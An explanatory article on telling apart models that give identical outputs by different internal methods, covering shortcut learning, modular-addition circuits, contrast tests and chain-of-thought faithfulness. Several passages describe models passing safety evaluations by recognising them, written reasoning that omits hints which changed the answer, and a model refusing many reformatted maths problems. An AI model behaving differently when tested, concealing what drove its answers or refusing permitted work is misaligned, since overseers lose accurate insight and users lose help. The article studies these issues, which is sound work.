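# Detecting When Identical AI Outputs Come from Different Internal Reasons

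## What does it mean for the same answer to have different reasons?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs match the answers the developers want. The developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but not the method the network learns. Two networks can reach the same answers by different methods, and one of those methods may fail when conditions change.

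Suppose two networks learn to sort pictures of simple objects into three classes, and in every available picture the squares are red, the ellipses green and the triangles blue. The first network learns to sort by shape and the second by colour. Both get every picture right on any test from the same collection, so their scores are the same. But if they are shown a blue square, the first puts it with the squares and the second puts it with the triangles.

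Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, set up this situation deliberately. They added colours to computer-drawn shapes and trained networks only on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all pointed to the same class. With just colour and shape, and three values of each, the possible combinations would form a three-by-three grid, with colours down the side and shapes along the top. The training pictures fill the diagonal. In the other six cells the cues disagree, so the network's answers there show which cue it follows. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues measured how often the network's answer matched that cue across the whole grid. A network that sorts only by colour scores 100 per cent for colour and 33.3 per cent for shape, because its answers match the shape only in the three diagonal cells out of nine.

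The researchers trained three quite different network designs, ten times each from different random starting weights. All three scored close to 100 per cent on colour. Two of the designs scored 33.3 per cent on the other cues, as expected from sorting by colour alone, while the third also made some use of size, shape and orientation. Ordinary training on this data therefore tends to produce a network that sorts by colour. To get networks that followed a less favoured cue, the researchers had to train on the whole grid, with labels that matched that cue.

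### The parts of a network

A network processes an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit takes on a number, called its activation, for a given input. A representation is the pattern of activations at one layer over a set of inputs. For example, a middle layer of the colour-sorter might give all red objects similar activations whatever their shape. At the end, the network gives each possible output a raw score, or logit, and a classifier picks the class with the highest logit. The mechanism is the internal computation that leads from the input to the output.

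Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, whose layers have two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. At any layer, the total equals the initial encoding of the text plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can isolate one head's output to study or remove it.

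### One input, a test set, every input

"The same answer" can mean agreement on as little as one input or across many. The shape-sorter and the colour-sorter agree about a red square, but so does a broken program that puts everything in the first class. After agreement on one input, further output tests could still reveal nearly any difference in behaviour, and a second, well-chosen picture may be enough to reveal one.

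Agreement on a whole test set is stronger evidence, though how strong depends on where the test set came from. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. New pictures from the same source also fit all three rules, so testing on more of them can't show which rule the network uses. The network had learned location, and it dropped to random guessing once the objects moved. Output tests can still reveal the rule in this case, but the tester has to change the right feature, which takes some idea of what the network might be using.

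Practical systems have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls it *underspecification*. One training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain but can behave very differently in use. The paper's examples include medical imaging and clinical risk prediction.

Two networks agree most widely when they give the same output for every possible input. Nobody could check this for most networks, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a case small enough to check completely. Their networks take the position of one pixel and return its colour, so running a network over all positions draws a picture that shows its complete behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where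 visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw the same skull using the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error.

We can also draw each unit in such a network as a picture, using its activation at every pixel, and when we compare the two networks this way, their internals look nothing alike. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network's internals as fractured, meaning that one idea is split into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, meaning that unrelated features interfere with one another. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a butterfly in *Are UFOs Real?*. The two networks produced nearly identical images, but the bred network's units showed simple patterns that shared the butterfly's symmetry, while the trained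 network's units showed lopsided, finely broken ones.

Here output tests can find only tiny errors in individual pixels. The difference shows when someone looks inside or alters the network. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights, they found that the bred networks were far better at varying the underlying concepts in the picture. They suspect that large models have the same internal disorder and that it harms their ability to generalise and to learn new things. This is still a hypothesis, and a network that draws one picture is weak evidence for it, since it has practically no untested inputs on which to generalise well or badly. Sheppard and colleagues add some evidence about learning. When they rewarded regular activations during training, a small transformer mastered an arithmetic task in about a twelfth of the steps that a standard method needed.

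### Two networks, or one network twice

In all these cases two networks receive the same input, but one network can also give the same answer to two inputs for different reasons. A classifier might classify images by shape when outlines are crisp and by colour when they are blurred, and be right both times. A language model might refuse one harmful request because it is harmful and another because the conversation resembles a safety test. A model may thus pass a safety evaluation because it has learned to recognise evaluations, which Barez and colleagues count among the basic limits of judging models by their outputs.

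Comparing two networks requires different tools from comparing two inputs to one network. Two networks have no common set of units. Even if they share a design, training from different random weights can give the fortieth unit a different role in each. Researchers therefore compare properties that don't depend on matching units, such as which inputs each network represents as similar. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) both do this. With one network and two inputs, the units are the same, so researchers can compare activations unit by unit. They can also use activation patching, which copies activations from one run into the other to see whether the output changes. Mechanistic anomaly detection also concerns a single network. It flags an output if the network produced it through a different internal process from the one it used on trusted examples.

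### What counts as the same mechanism

Suppose two colour-sorters start from different random weights. After training, their weights still differ, and perhaps different units do the sorting. Whether they share a mechanism depends on the level at which we describe them. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. In Marr's example, a cash register solves the problem of addition, so the order of the goods must not affect the total. A child who adds from right to left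 and carries digits may follow the same algorithm as the register with none of the same parts.

Systems that sort a list, for example, can differ at the middle level alone. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives bubble sort, merge sort and quick sort as examples of algorithms. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and combines them. Both methods are correct and always return the same sorted list of numbers.

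By this standard, the two colour-sorters may differ only in implementation. The shape-sorter and the colour-sorter differ more deeply. They look like two algorithms for one problem on the diagonal pictures, but they compute different functions over all possible pictures because they give different answers for the blue square. A claim that two networks "work the same way" is incomplete unless it specifies a level, and researchers have talked past each other by leaving the level out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses Marr's levels to explain how networks with different-looking circuits (the sets of components that carry out a behaviour) could share a more abstract algorithm.

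Two systems can behave the same way while processing information very differently. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, imagines an extreme case. Programmers go through every exchange that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite list, and store the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After each reply from the person, it searches again for exchanges that match the conversation so far. The machine would answer anything sensibly, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

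No one could build Block's machine. His rough figures of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences and about 100 sentences an hour give 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and that a machine only has to be possible to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published answer to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

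The example is useful to an evaluator whichever side is right about intelligence, because it shows that looking up replies and working them out can produce the same hour of conversation. The replies differ once the stored exchanges run out. A milder version of this can occur in trained networks. If test questions have leaked into the training text, a network can reproduce answers it has seen, and Barez and colleagues report that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a score.

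### When a different mechanism is a worse one

Block argued that a system can be intelligent even if its mechanism is strange to us. He imagined Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His machine does not count as intelligent because of the particular kind of processing it does.

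A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the test data because of a correlation there, and fails where the correlation is absent. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) states these two conditions as "predictive under the training distribution but unstable under shift". The definition doesn't depend on how odd the rule looks to a person. Merge sort may be unfamiliar to someone who sorts cards by hand, but it isn't a shortcut. Barez and colleagues point out that a network trained on chess or Go may settle on solutions its developers never anticipated, and that people might learn from them.

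The definition of a shortcut also depends on what the developer wanted. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task was to sort objects by colour, a network that sorts them by shape is taking a shortcut. A network can also use more than one cue. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that when a picture has the shape of one thing and the texture of another, a network may answer by texture and still encode the shape in its middle layers. Testing a network on such pictures shows which cue determines its answer when the two conflict, but not how much it depends on each cue for ordinary pictures, where they agree.

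Evaluators care about the mechanism behind an answer because they can test only a limited number of inputs, and the mechanism determines what happens on the rest. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions.

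Sometimes the reason matters even when every answer is acceptable. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine form for the doctor. Spanish requires a gender, so the translation is valid. If all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors, a single unit in the network that controls the masculine form might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. An evaluator could not tell which from the training data. Lee and colleagues add that some regulations forbid the use of protected characteristics in certain decisions, so an evaluator may have to establish the reason as well as the result.

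Scimeca and colleagues found a case of this kind when they trained networks on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. The networks relied most on ethnicity, but none of the three cues fully accounted for their perfect scores, which suggests that the networks also used something in the photographs that nobody had labelled.

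## Do trained networks really solve one task by different methods?

Scimeca and colleagues had to change the training data to get a network that sorted by shape. A stricter test is to train networks on the same task in the ordinary way and check whether their methods still differ. This requires working out what each network does inside, which is far easier in a small network than in a large one. Researchers have reported that the language models GPT-2 and Pythia solve one language task with different circuits, but they have studied addition on a clock, a simpler task, much more closely.

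In modular addition, numbers wrap round when they reach a fixed value, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2, because 14 is two hours past 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions, so researchers can check every one. If two networks answer them all correctly, there is no untested input on which a shortcut could fail, and the networks can differ only in method.

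### Adding angles and averaging points

Zhong and colleagues described two methods they named Clock and Pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. A network learns an embedding for each number, which is a list of coordinates that represents it. In many of these networks, a pair of coordinates puts the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30 degrees and the numbers are arranged like the hours on a clock face, with 0 in place of 12. At a higher frequency, neighbouring numbers are further apart, and the full sequence goes round the circle several times.

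The Clock method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier transformer, adds the two angles:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates together and combine the products. Since cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a+b)), and a similar rule holds for the sine, this gives the point at angle w(a+b).
3. Compare that point with the position of each possible answer c. The logit for c is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

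The Pizza method never multiplies the inputs:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which lies somewhere inside the circle. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.
3. Double the midpoint's angle while keeping its distance from the centre, and compare the result with each c. The logit is proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. On the clock face, 0 + 2 and 5 + 9 both equal 2. The midpoint of the first pair lies in the direction of 1, and the midpoint of the second lies in the direction of 7, directly opposite. Doubling either direction gives 2, since twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock face.

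For 5 + 9 at this single frequency, the Clock method adds 150 and 270 degrees to get 420, the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The Pizza method gives the same answer, but every logit is half as large, because 5 and 9 are four hours apart and the extra factor is cos 60° = 0.5. For 4 + 10, the inputs are six hours apart, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre has no direction to double, so all twelve Pizza logits are zero.

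| Possible answer c | Clock, 5 + 9 | Pizza, 5 + 9 | Clock, 4 + 10 | Pizza, 4 + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |

A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. One network that Zhong and colleagues analysed relied mainly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two inputs 29 apart, the Pizza factor is only 0.08 at frequency 3, but 0.44 at frequency 17 and 0.39 at frequency 44.

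The researchers confirmed this by removing circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right, and even with one circle, its accuracy did not depend on how far apart the inputs were.

### How the researchers told them apart

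Both networks pick the correct answer every time, so Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements to tell them apart. One was gradient symmetry. A gradient measures how much a logit would change if an embedding moved slightly. The Pizza method uses only the sum of the two points, so moving either point has the same effect. The Clock method multiplies the points' coordinates together, so the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. Averaged over a sample of inputs and possible answers, the similarity between the two gradients was 99.37 per cent in their Pizza example and 33.36 per cent in their Clock example.

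The other measurement is based on the extra factor in the Pizza formula, which should make the logit of the correct answer depend on the difference a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference, and divided that by how much it varies among all pairs. A score near 0 means the difference largely determines the logit. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

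The network's design affects which method it learns. Attention can multiply quantities from different inputs, as Clock requires. Pizza only needs absolute values, which the MLP can produce easily. Zhong and colleagues built transformers with an adjustable "attention rate". At 0 the attention is the same for every input, and at 1 it works normally. Low rates mostly produced Pizza and high rates mostly produced Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks the boundary moved to a higher rate, perhaps because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. The researchers suspected there were hybrids near the boundary, in which some circles used Clock and others used Pizza.

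The networks also learned methods other than Clock and Pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those methods unexplained.

Even for the networks they did explain, the logits can suggest the wrong method. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer with constant attention, which should give Pizza. They fitted both formulas to its logits, and the Clock formula fitted better, with an R² (the share of variation a formula accounts for) of 0.98 against 0.86. This happened because most of the MLP's units also carried a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))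 to the logits. For inputs on opposite sides of the circle, −cos(w(a−b)) equals 1, so the term is strongest where the Pizza logits vanish. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the MLP's output that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85.

An evaluator who had only the logits would probably have named the wrong method. Yip and colleagues also worked out how the MLP doubles the angle, which earlier work had checked only by running every input. Each unit adds something like one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent.

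### Are Clock and Pizza the same algorithm?

In 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argued that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 12 = 3 × 4. The remainders after dividing by each factor then identify the answer. For example, to find 5 + 9 modulo 12, start with the sum, 14. It leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, and 2 is the only one of those four numbers that does the same, so the answer is 2.

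A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use, but the paper argues that networks do something similar. Each unit is active for a group of numbers that lie near one another on its circle. The paper calls this group an approximate coset, because it resembles the exact cosets in the theorem. Units with another frequency arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle, so they pick out a different group. The correct answer is in every group, so its logit is the highest. The number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

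The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In every design, a simple wave in a plus a simple wave in b described the input to nearly every first-layer unit well. When the researchers replaced the units in MLPs with fitted waves, the networks mostly kept their accuracy. For modulus 66, which is not prime, all the designs favoured frequencies that match its factors, as expected from the theory.

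This reply is compatible with the original claim. Both logit formulas contain cos(w(a+b−c)), which is high for a group of answers around the correct one, and the abstract algorithm describes what that shared part does. It doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, which is the step where Clock and Pizza differ. The paper compares them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. In terms of Marr's levels, the two methods are the same algorithm under a coarse description but different algorithms under a finer one. The finer description still matters for some predictions. If someone removes all but one circle, a Pizza network should fail on inputs that are nearly opposite, while a Clock network should not.

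A second paper from largely the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger objection that the two designs hardly differ even at the finer level. The researchers downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, and collected the inputs to all the hidden units that shared a frequency. If the Clock network really added angles before this point, its values should form a ring. In both networks the values formed a flat disc, as midpoints would, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

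They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most. In both transformer designs, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention, those pairs clustered where a and b were equal. By their measure of distance between distributions, the two transformer designs differed by 0.03. A design that received its two inputs side by side, without adding them first, differed from the others by 0.17 to 0.29. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

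This claim seems slightly too strong given the researchers' own figures. Gradient symmetry still separated the two transformer designs by 0.78 on the same kind of measure, though some individual networks overlapped. With ordinary attention, a few units also responded to the sum a + b before the MLP, so attention was doing some of the multiplication that Clock requires. The design with side-by-side inputs formed a clearly different shape in its first layer, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which the researchers treat as a fuller version of the disc.

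So the networks do differ, but only in degree, and the sharp division into two algorithms now looks doubtful. The dispute also gives evaluators reason to be cautious about their methods, because Zhong and colleagues had a fully specified task, perfect accuracy and several measurements that agreed, and other researchers could still dispute what their Clock network was doing.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

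The skull networks of Kumar and colleagues show a starker contrast. The researchers converted the bred network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout with random weights and trained it on the picture for 100,000 steps. The second network could therefore have arrived at the same solution as the bred network, but gradient descent found a different one.

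Kumar and colleagues compared the networks by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In another bred network, which drew an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained networks usually smeared the picture and broke its symmetry.

The units' activations suggest why. Symmetry appeared early in the bred skull network, which then built both halves of the face from the same units and needed only 24 distinct activation patterns. The trained network showed no symmetry until its output layer, as if it had learned each half separately. The researchers chose the paper's examples to show both networks at their best and published the complete set so that readers could check the choice.

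One doubt about this comparison is that the trained network might contain orderly features spread over many units, which looking at single units or weights would miss. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the activations along the directions in which they varied most, but this made the trained network look only slightly tidier. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the features line up with units. The bred network's skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's still fell apart. Another doubt is that the disorder might come from the bred networks' unusual units, which compute functions such as sines and bell curves, but networks trained with standard units were just as disordered.

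These experiments show how each network responds when its weights change. This response matters for further training, which changes the weights, but it does not affect how well the trained network draws its skull, because the weights stay fixed while the network is in use.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the disorder. Kumar and colleagues stress the route each network took. The bred skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later generations could build on that symmetry. In an earlier experiment they cite, the same evolutionary algorithm worked towards a fixed target picture, without people choosing, and produced larger networks than those Picbreeder's visitors had bred. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The skull these models bred mostly stayed a skull when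 its network's weights changed, but no part of the network corresponded neatly to the opening and closing of an eye or a mouth.

Training can also produce networks closer to the bred ones under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed each weight in a network slightly, asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object, and scored the network by the share of weights that passed. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly with more or fewer. The pattern of connections also mattered. No weights passed after three standard methods of removing connections, but some did after a method that removed near-duplicate units, even though the resulting networks were the same size.

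Sheppard and colleagues rewarded a network for regular activations, using a second network that tried to compress and reconstruct them. A butterfly network trained this way had much more regular internals. Disorder is thus a common result of ordinary training on these pictures, but researchers can reduce it while still using gradient descent.

### Does the same disorder exist in large models?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that trained networks do solve one task by different methods, but their evidence is indirect. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o, a later model, could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed when the list contained words. A general procedure for counting or replacing items should work equally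 well whatever the items are, so the researchers infer that these models had separate procedures for different cases.

The inference is plausible, but it rests on only three trials per question, and other faults could produce the same errors. A model might have one counting procedure and fail at an earlier step, such as recognising which words name things to count. GPT-4 answered the animal question correctly, but as with the skull, better answers cannot show whether a model has acquired a single procedure or learned enough separate ones to cover the case. Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell which is true of GPT-4.

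Studies of model internals give the hypothesis firmer support. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board partly through narrow rules about particular squares, where a person would use one general rule for the whole board. They also cite work on a Claude model that added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the total. These cases show that language models can assemble correct answers from many partial rules. Such rules are not necessarily worse, since a rough estimate and an exact last digit can together give a reliable sum.

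Each skull network learned one picture, while a language model learns from an enormous range of text in which the same ideas recur in many settings. That variety might force a network to merge its separate procedures or let it add more. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more to see which happens, but leave that experiment to future work.

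## How much can tests of outputs and written reasoning reveal?

Many evaluators cannot look inside the model they are testing, because companies usually offer their strongest models through a website or a programming interface that returns text but no activations. Output tests require fewer resources than internal methods, so they set the baseline that internal methods have to beat. They cannot distinguish two networks that give the same answer to every possible question, like the modular-addition transformers. In most practical cases, though, some questions would expose a shortcut if the evaluator knew which ones to ask.

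In a contrast test, an evaluator who suspects a particular shortcut picks inputs on which the shortcut and the sound rule give different answers, then checks which answer the model gives. The blue square is a contrast test for the shape-sorter and the colour-sorter.

### A contrast test for language

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a well-known contrast test for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence guarantees that a second is true. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" guarantees "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. If the actor and the judge swap places in the first sentence, the word-matching rule still gives the answer yes, which is now wrong.

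The researchers had reason to suspect this rule because MNLI, a standard training collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, contained 2,158 pairs that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of those 261 had "not" or a similar word in the first sentence only, so a network could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep matching words everywhere else.

McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, covers the word-matching shortcut and two narrower versions of it. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in any order, so a network couldn't guess the answer from what usually happens in the world. They also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant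 constructions, so that unfamiliar verbs would not explain a failure.

The strongest network tested was BERT, a leading language model at the time, which scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test questions. Its scores on HANS varied greatly depending on whether the shortcut gave the right answer.

| Suspected shortcut: say yes if the second sentence is... | Example where the shortcut fails | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
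|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

If these sentences were merely too hard for BERT, it should have scored near 50 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. It scored far below that because it kept giving the answer the shortcut predicts. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, and crowd workers scored only 76 per cent on it. But they were about equally accurate when the correct answer was yes (75 per cent) and when it was no (77 per cent), so difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's lopsided errors.

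Even so, BERT did not always follow the word-matching rule. It got 39 per cent right on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not mean that the actor saw the doctor. It got none right when the subject and object changed places. Other research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the information needed for this task but did not use it.

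McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to about 100 per cent on every part of HANS. To check whether it had learned the sound rule, they repeated the training with some sentence types left out. BERT still got every subject–object swap right when those were left out, but when passive sentences with the answer yes were left out, it got all of them wrong. The training data still contained passive sentences with the answer no, so BERT may have learned to answer no to all passives. That would be a new shortcut, and BERT's score after the full training did not show how easily it could learn one. Passing a contrast test is much weaker evidence that a model learned the sound rule if it has trained on similar questions.

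### Recall and reasoning in current models

The shortcut evaluators most often suspect in today's language models is recall of test questions that leaked into the training text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a sequence of words almost exactly, which usually works only when the wording changes little. It distinguishes this from comprehension, which still works after rewording but relies on learned patterns of which words occur together. Either can produce a right answer without reasoning, so passing a reworded test doesn't show that the model reasoned.

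How much a test reveals depends on what the evaluator changes. Suppose a benchmark includes the problem of counting the ways five people can sit in a row, which is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. If the evaluator changes five people to six, a model that has memorised the number 120 will fail, but one that has memorised the method will pass. If the evaluator instead seats the five people at a round table and counts rotations as the same arrangement, the answer is 24, but the memorised method still gives 120.

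*MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes this distinction between simple and hard changes. Earlier altered benchmarks mostly replaced names and numbers, which left the solution steps intact. *MATH-Perturb* edits problems from MATH, a standard collection, so that they need different and harder skills. A lower score could therefore mean that the model relied on memory or that the new problem is too hard for it. The wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. In the seating example, an answer of 120, unlike 30, suggests a memorised method.

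*ReverseMath* (2026) pairs problems that share a context but ask for different things. It also cites research suggesting that memorisation and reasoning can coexist in one model. If so, there may be no single answer to whether a model recalls or reasons, and an evaluator would have to work out how much each contributes to its answers on a given kind of question.

Scores can also drop on altered problems for reasons unrelated to recall. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed transformations to the structure of its problems, so a model has to decode each problem before it can start on the mathematics. All five open-weight models lost accuracy, and larger ones did no better than smaller ones. The three closed models mostly handled the altered problems, except that Claude refused to answer many of them.

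A refusal doesn't show how Claude solves mathematics problems. The open-weight models' errors are also hard to interpret, because some came from trouble reading the altered text or from losing track during a long decoding. The researchers therefore ran another test that needed no decoding, in which they put several ordinary problems into one query and scored only the last. A model that fails this test has failed on a problem in its original wording, so unfamiliar formatting and a lack of memorised text don't explain the failure well.

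All these tests depend on the evaluator already suspecting the right shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found theirs by thinking about the training data, and they found the possible rule about passives only because they happened to leave out the right sentences. A test for word matching would miss a network that relies on sentence length. Following the shortcut on a well-controlled contrast test is good evidence that a model uses something like it, at least on those inputs. If the model passes, the evaluator can rule out only the shortcuts that the questions could expose.

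### Does the written reasoning give the reason?

Evaluators could avoid some of this guesswork if a model's output included the reasons behind its answer. Many current language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it includes the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they give the model a reason to choose a particular answer, usually a hint in the question, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

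Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They put biased features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 39 per cent.

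Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask each of 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model changes its answer to the one in the hint.
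4. For those cases, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used as a judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

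A second method of judging the same texts gave noticeably different results. It first searched for key phrases, such as a mention of a professor's belief, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If there was no match, three other language models voted on whether the text contained an acknowledgement.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and votes |
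|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the gap comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while a key phrase shows only that the reasoning mentioned it. If a model writes that a professor favours B, then justifies B on other grounds, the phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. Young says that the models' rankings stay stable between the two methods, but the published figures show large exceptions. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by key phrases and votes, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh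 by Claude Sonnet 4's judgements, at 68.3 per cent.

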